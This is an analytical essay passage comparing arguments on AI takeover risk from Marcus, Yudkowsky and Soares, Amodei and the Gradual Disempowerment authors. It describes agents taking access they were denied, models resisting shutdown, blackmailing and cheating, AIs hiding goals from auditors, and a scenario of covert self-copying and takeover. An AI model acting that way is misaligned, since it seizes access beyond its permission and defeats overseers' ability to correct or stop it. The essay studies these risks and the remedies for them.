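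A much larger disaster therefore requires something that prevents people from switching the AI off or makes doing so useless. The damage may be immediate, as with a nuclear launch. The owner may refuse to switch it off, as Musk does in Marcus's scenario. People may depend on the system too much to do without it. Or the AI may prevent them from switching it off because it couldn't then finish its task. Only this last case involves the convergence thesis, so Marcus can describe a loss of control without it. But he ends his July 2025 essay by imagining an AI that causes great harm "deliberately or otherwise". To do so deliberately, an AI would need a goal, and he doesn't say where the goal would come from.

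Since then, mediocre AI with too much access has become harder to distinguish from AI that seeks power. In 2023 Marcus assumed that companies would give AI its access. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents obtained access that OpenAI had tried to deny them, because they thought it would help them pass a test. They were not superintelligent, and as far as anyone knows they had no lasting ambitions. An AI can be unreliable, and so mediocre in Marcus's sense, and still see that more access would be useful.

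Marcus has also undermined his earlier reason for dismissing the paperclip machine, that common sense and a basic law against harming humans would stop it. In December 2025, Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* quoted him saying that "you can't really align" language models. If you tell them not to harm humans, he said, they do it anyway, or at least might.

This is too strong as a description of what models do. Telling o3 and GPT-5 to comply almost eliminated their resistance to shutdown, though it had much less effect on Grok 4, the model whose launch had alarmed Marcus. Marcus thinks alignment can't work until AI can represent moral principles and reason about them. But such an AI could reason well about morality without caring about it, as Bensinger told Davis in 2015.

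### Would his remedies stop a machine that seeks power?

Marcus has asked for more than voluntary promises. In his 2023 TED talk, *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, he called for a global nonprofit organisation to regulate AI, and that May he told the US Senate that AI needed a national or international agency. By July 2025 he also wanted legal liability, audits, malpractice standards and international treaties, and hoped for an end to putting language models into military systems.

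Keeping AI out of weapons and other critical systems would help against mistakes, misuse and takeover. It lowers an AI's chance of taking over, which in Carlsmith's calculation also makes an attempt less attractive. But a rule about access is harder to enforce against an agent that looks for ways round it. A bank can keep an unreliable program away from its payment system by not connecting it. If the program is good at finding weaknesses in software, the bank also has to stop it from connecting itself.

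Audits have a similar limit. An auditor who asks Grok a few hundred questions will probably discover that it makes antisemitic remarks, because Grok has no reason to hide them. An AI that expects developers to retrain it if it fails an audit has a reason to behave well during one. Auditors could still catch it by studying its internal workings or testing it when it doesn't know anyone is watching, so Marcus's proposal would have to include these methods.

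Liability works best for harms that a company could afford to pay for. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could earn $20 billion from a product that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $5 billion, and it would still expect to profit from the release. This holds whether the damage comes from terrorists or from the AI itself. For dangers that large, a regulator needs the power to block a release, a power Marcus's agency could have.

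People who fear takeover can reply that all this might succeed and still leave the larger danger in place. Even if companies made AI reliable and regulators kept it away from criminals, an AI with an unwanted goal would have a reason to hide it, and greater reliability would make it better at carrying out its plans. As the technology improves, mistakes by mediocre AI should become less of a problem while the danger from power-seeking AI grows. Yudkowsky had said much the same at the roundtable.

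A rogue AI and a reckless owner also call for different kinds of control. Solving alignment, in the sense of making an AI always obey its owner, would prevent the AI from going rogue but would make a reckless owner, such as the Musk of Marcus's scenario, more dangerous. Strict laws about who may own AI would not prevent a careful owner from losing control of it.

In 2023 Marcus said we should treat language models as a dress rehearsal for future AI that might be harder to control, and he told Axios the same thing. The rehearsal can help if inspectors, courts and companies learn to find dangerous systems and withdraw them quickly. But they would also have to practise on agents that try to get round restrictions or mislead their overseers, because they could learn to manage a merely unreliable chatbot without ever facing an AI that has a reason to resist them.

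## Two recent statements of the risk: Yudkowsky and Soares, and Amodei

Marcus can leave the convergence thesis out because he worries mainly about what people will do with unreliable AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares need it because they expect the AI itself to be the danger. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their September 2025 book for general readers, argues that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Four months later Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a long essay on the risks of AI. He too thinks an AI might try to take over the world, but he doesn't think the argument from convergent goals makes this probable.

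### The argument without its name

The book seems to leave out only the name "instrumental convergence", though some readers thought it had left out the idea. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in the fifth chapter what motive an AI would have for wiping us out, as their online *Resources for Chapter 5* confirm. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) illustrates the idea with orangutans. Most people wish them no harm, but we destroy their forests because we want the land. LeCun had used orangutans to show that an intelligent animal need not want to dominate anyone, but this example shows that one species can ruin another without wanting to dominate it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

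The name does appear in the book's online supplement, where Yudkowsky and Soares give the reasoning in more detail. They write that nobody can guess where a passing driver is going, but almost every driver has to stop for fuel. They then imagine a new superintelligence that cares about thousands or millions of strange things, none of which it could achieve best by keeping people happy, alive and free. It would avoid alarming anyone until it had a hidden copy of itself running, perhaps in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. It would hire people for small, innocent-looking tasks until it had its own supply chains. Then it would make sure that people could not interfere with it or build a rival.

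The possibility of a rival gives the AI a deadline it doesn't control, so it might have to act before it is ready. Yudkowsky and Soares also state a premise that Yudkowsky left out at the roundtable with Marcus: the AI gains from having the universe to itself if some of its preferences are open-ended and can never be fully satisfied. If one warehouse could satisfy everything an AI wanted, even ten million different things, the AI would have little use for the rest of the universe.

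MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter text from 2025 written mainly by Rob Bensinger, also makes the argument without naming it. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle, like a wall, and so is anyone who tries to shut the AI down or change its goal. MIRI thinks such an AI could kill us in the ways Yudkowsky had described to Marcus: it might use up what we live on, remove us because we could build a rival, or overheat the Earth. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

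MIRI thinks our ignorance of an AI's goals should not comfort us, because most possible goals would turn out badly. It compares the situation to a lottery, in which you either win or lose but your chance of winning is not 50 per cent. This comparison has the same weakness as the theorems about random goals, because the number of bad goals hardly matters if developers can usually pick a good one.

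So MIRI needs another argument to show that developers can't choose an AI's goals. MIRI argues that training rewards behaviour without determining the goals behind it. Like Soares, it compares training to evolution, but it uses the example of junk food instead of contraception.

### What the reviewers attacked

The book's critics have said little against the claim that an AI indifferent to us would take what we need. Clara Collier comes closest to disputing it in *More Was Possible* (2025). She quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying they could almost end the fifth chapter as soon as it begins, because a future full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to fulfil alien purposes. She objects that they treat this as obvious and seem to resent having to defend it.

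They do reply to the hopes that an AI might find people useful, trade with us, prefer an altered kind of human, keep us as pets, or not care enough to kill us. Collier finds some of the replies good and others less convincing, but doesn't say which. She complains that all of them are in substance from 2008 or earlier. Elsewhere in the review, she writes that AI safety advocates still widely agree that a superintelligence would be inclined towards world domination, so she is hardly rejecting the thesis.

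She mainly disputes fast takeoff, a sudden jump from AI that is less able than people to AI that is far more able. She argues that without it, people would have more than one chance to get alignment right. Max Harms replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book doesn't need a fast takeoff. In its long fictional story, an AI called Sable can't improve itself much until it has defeated humanity. Harms also thinks an AI would have the same reasons to want power however fast AI improves.

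He is right about the weak thesis, since money and computers are useful at any speed. But speed affects whether an AI should try to take over, because an AI with no great lead over people and other AIs is more likely to fail. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that thousands of AIs could wait together for the day when an attack would succeed. Suppose 1,000 AIs share such a plan, and each has a 1 per cent chance of giving it away. If they decide independently, the chance that the secret holds is

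0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004 per cent

If the AIs are copies of one model, they may all decide alike, and the chance could be as high as 99 per cent. So Collier's objection bears on the strong thesis, but its force depends on both how different the AIs are and how fast they improve.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. He doubts that a superintelligence would want to disempower us, but his reason concerns how it would get its goals. Like Christiano, he thinks evolution is a poor guide to AI training, because developers can pause, test the results and change course. He also finds Sable's world implausible, because an AI there can solve the Riemann hypothesis while its makers do no real safety testing and there are no meaningful AI laws.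 AI companies already test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, and California and New York have passed laws that require developers to be open about safety. Kraus is right about that part of the story, though tests and laws may not be enough.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, attack the same premise more fiercely in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They deny that evolution is a good model for training. Evolution can select only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think upbringing is a better comparison. Someone who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will probably think so too. That is a fair point about what people come to believe, but people can learn a value and still look for ways around it when there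 is enough to gain. When the Church condemned interest in medieval Europe, merchants found ways to collect it under other names.

Barnett and colleagues also object that all the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite is recognisably human, including blackmail, flattery and Grok's praise of Hitler. This weakens the claim that training produces alien minds, but a human mind can also do great harm with power, as Hitler's did. One reader replied that any person who became superintelligent might be a disaster, because people want different things. The convergence thesis doesn't require alien goals, only goals that conflict with ours over resources or control. An AI with human-like motives would be more likely to care whether we lived, so the objection is a stronger argument against the risk of extinction than against the risk of losing control.

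Their complaint that the theory can't be tested is partly right. Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour in its favour, but call friendly behaviour weak evidence because companies train models to seem friendly. If seeing bad behaviour would make you more confident in the theory, though, not seeing it must make you less confident. For example, if you think the theory is 60 per cent likely, expect blackmail in a test with a probability of one half, and would go up to 70 per cent if you saw it, you must go down to 50 per cent if you don't. Blackmail has nearly disappeared from Anthropic's tests, and this should count against the theory, though only slightly if the models had read about the test.

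### Amodei's essay

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think much faster than everyone else, suddenly appear in one country. He would worry about what the country intended, but also about terrorists who hired its people, a dictator or company that controlled it, the shock to the economy and the effects of very rapid change. Only the country's intentions correspond to an AI's goals, so most of his case would survive if the convergence thesis were false.

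Amodei thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, so the risk depends on whether it would. One answer, which he attributes to LeCun, is that a trained machine would have no source for such an impulse. Amodei replies that models already deceive, cheat and blackmail, although nobody wanted them to.

He also rejects the opposite answer, that AI will inevitably seek power. He describes the usual argument for it without naming it. In that argument, developers train a model on many different tasks, and gaining power helps with all of them. The model learns this lesson, either as a habit or as a way of reasoning about each new task, and then applies it in the real world.

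Amodei says this "mistakes a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He also objects, more specifically, that the argument assumes an AI with a single narrow goal and no concern about how it gets there. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers have found that models learn many different human-like characters from the text they train on, and that later training mostly selects among these. Training can teach a model how to do its work as well as what to achieve. A model that has learned to keep accounts the way an honest bookkeeper does might never consider embezzlement, even if the money would be useful.

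This is a real challenge to the step from the weak thesis to the strong one, and none of the book's three critics makes it. Later events support it only in part. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July kept going because they thought it would help them pass a test. That looks more like the behavior predicted by the argument Amodei rejects than like an AI acting as a character from a novel. But other agents refused to join in, as one would expect if character matters.

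### What he offers instead

Amodei still thinks the danger is real. He argues that models develop many kinds of strange behaviour, and that some of it will be persistent and destructive. As models become more capable, that could threaten humanity, and we can recognise the danger without knowing in advance how it will happen. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction. It might decide that humanity deserves to die for what it has done to animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. It might even seek power because it has picked up the personality of someone who enjoys power, rather than because it has worked out that power would be useful.

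In one of his examples, Anthropic told Claude during training not to cheat in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help researchers understand the environments. The destructive behaviour didn't have to help Claude achieve anything, so the convergence thesis would not have predicted this misalignment.

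But this kind of argument supports a lower probability, because Amodei needs the AI to go wrong in a particular way, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think almost any way of going wrong would be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance that a powerful AI develops a lasting goal nobody intended. If one such goal in 50 is destructive in itself, the risk is 0.4 per cent. If half of them would lead the AI to take power from people because power is useful, the risk is 10 per cent.

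Amodei's argument still relies partly on the thesis. He warns that a misaligned model might recognise a safety test and hide its intentions. A model that wanted to punish humanity would have a reason to do this because its developers would otherwise retrain it, and it would need money, computers and access to carry out its plan. Avoiding retraining and acquiring resources are both convergent instrumental goals. Amodei doesn't use them to explain why an AI would turn against us, but he relies on the first to explain why we might not notice in time.

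### Did he misstate the argument?

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, objected on Liron Shapira's programme that Amodei keeps arguing in the essay against people who call disaster inevitable (*What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*). "If I thought it was inevitable, I would just be relaxing," he said. He thinks people can avoid disaster by not building superintelligence, so the question is whether the risk is high enough to justify stopping.

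Stewart put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if someone built a superintelligence with current methods, and at about 75 per cent overall. If we take the first figure as exactly 90 per cent and ignore every other route to disaster, he must think there is about an 83 per cent chance that someone will build it that way. So he thinks disaster would be close to certain if the machine were built, but he doesn't think we are bound to die. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also makes a conditional claim, but states it without qualification.

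Stewart's complaint about the demand for proof is better, since it is reasonable to close a bridge without proof that it will fall. But Amodei also denies that misalignment is "even probable, from first principles", so dropping the word "inevitable" would not settle the disagreement. Amodei's point about hidden assumptions is a good reason to be less confident in the argument. It shows that the argument hasn't established how likely the outcome is, which doesn't mean the outcome is unlikely.

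Shapira argued that the case for doom doesn't depend on the details of training, because any AI that can do superhuman work must be able to rank plans by how well they would succeed, and some of the best plans will be dirty tricks. He compared this ability to an engine and the AI's personality to the steering. A very capable AI will surely know that the tricks exist, but it can know that a plan would work without choosing it, and Amodei's argument is about the AI's personality. GPT-5.5 could presumably see that taking another team's credits would solve its budget problem, but it reported the shortfall instead.

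The dispute about single goals is more interesting. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the number of things a superintelligence wants "bears zero relevance to anything". Writers talk about paperclips alone because one goal is easier to explain than a hundred. That is true of paperclips and staples, but the number of goals can matter in two ways. Suppose an AI has 100 independent wants and each has a 5 per cent chance of being insatiable. The chance that at least one is insatiable is

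1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 per cent

So an AI with many goals may be more likely to want everything, not less. But if each want also has a 2 per cent chance of giving some weight to the welfare of living people, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. They could add that even if an AI wanted something involving people, satisfying that want might not be good for people. An AI that liked to hear people say thank you might be satisfied with recordings. Still, if Amodei is right that models absorb a wide range of human motives, some concern for people is more likely, and a small amount could be enough to keep us alive, even if it didn't keep us in charge.

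Zvi adds that an AI guided by rules or virtues would want power too. Such an AI may well find power useful, but a rule against theft limits how it can get power. He also expects a sufficiently advanced AI to outgrow its psychological complexity and act optimally. That would answer Amodei if it were true. Zvi's evidence is that people behave this way when they become very good at something, but becoming an expert at chess doesn't make someone stop caring about her children.

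### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that doesn't require power-seeking AI. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, people lose the influence the roles gave them. They may still vote and choose what to buy, but this gives them less control as money and public opinion come to depend on AI. Losses in one area make losses in the others worse, until people can no longer recover their influence.

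Amodei has a similar worry about wealth. He writes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that the social contract may fail if that need disappears. He also imagines people who let an AI tell them what to do and say all day, and live well but without freedom.

In this story, no AI needs goals of its own, and each could do exactly what its owner asked. If a factory owner's competitors are replacing their workers, she may lose her business unless she replaces hers, and an obedient AI will help her do it. Making every AI loyal to its user therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

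The argument does need a related claim about organisations. Suppose one company reinvests enough to grow by 10 per cent a year, while another spends more on its employees and grows by 5 per cent. If they start at the same size, the first will be about ten times as large after 50 years. Neither has to seek power for its own sake, and the first need not have planned to outgrow the second. Competition favours organisations that gather resources, so we may end up with many of them. This resembles instrumental convergence, but it works through selection rather than an AI's reasoning, and people can observe it today.

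Yudkowsky and Soares don't take slow catastrophes very seriously. In the supplement, they mention people who fear that AI will persuade humanity to stop having children and die out over a century. They reply that an AI would prefer a faster plan, because less can go wrong in a week than in a hundred years. That is a good answer if the AI has a plan, but it doesn't address Kulveit and colleagues, who describe what could happen without anyone planning it.

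The weak point in their argument is that people would have many years to notice what was happening. Voters could tax AI companies, keep certain decisions for people or use AI to help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues have to show that these remedies would fail or come too late, which is harder to show for a slow process than for a sudden takeover.

### Evidence and precautions

| Case | What it has to show | What would count against it | Precautions it supports |
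|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Developers can't give a superintelligence goals that leave room for us, and it would be able to defeat us | Goals that developers can predict, and that stay the same as AIs gain ability and freedom | A worldwide halt, with international monitoring of AI chips |
| Amodei, on an AI's own goals | There is a real chance that some powerful AI becomes persistently destructive, for whatever reason | Strange behaviour that becomes rarer with each generation, even when models don't know anyone is testing them | Training in good character, inspection of models' internal workings, monitoring, and laws that require disclosure |
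| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Institutions serve people largely because they need them, and people couldn't win their influence back | People who keep their income and political influence while AI does more of the work | Measuring human influence, and limits on what people hand over to AI |

Amodei wants light rules now and stricter ones if stronger evidence of danger appears. This works best if dangerous AIs show clear signs of being dangerous. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer is about to build an AI that would cause a catastrophe. If there is an 80 per cent chance that people will see clear signs and stop in time, the remaining risk is 2 per cent. If the AI has a reason to hide those signs and the chance falls to 20 per cent, the remaining risk is 8 per cent. The more weight someone gives to the convergence thesis, the less they can rely on waiting for evidence. Amodei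 hopes to avoid this problem through research that looks inside a model, since its internal workings may be harder to disguise than its behaviour.

Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of 2024's most powerful chips without international monitoring. Collier thinks such a policy is impossible to implement and would wreck the global economy. Harms answers that eight of these chips cost more than $200,000, so few people own that many, and that everyone could keep using existing AI. Amodei considers a halt untenable because authoritarian countries would keep building AI. He would instead deny them chips and let democracies use the time gained to build AI more carefully.

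A treaty might need less agreement about the danger than this dispute suggests. Suppose a leader values being first to superintelligence at 100, keeping to the treaty at 50 and human extinction at −1,000. If *r* is the chance that building it causes extinction, and the other side keeps its word, secretly breaking the treaty is worthwhile only if

100 × (1 − *r*) − 1,000 × *r* > 50

which means that *r* must be below about 4.5 per cent. A leader who thought the risk was 10 per cent would have reason to comply, although MIRI's own estimate is above 90. But if the leader expects the other side to cheat, the risk is there either way, and it may seem better to be first. Inspectors who can find hidden data centres would therefore do more for such a treaty than another argument about whether the risk is 10 per cent or 90.
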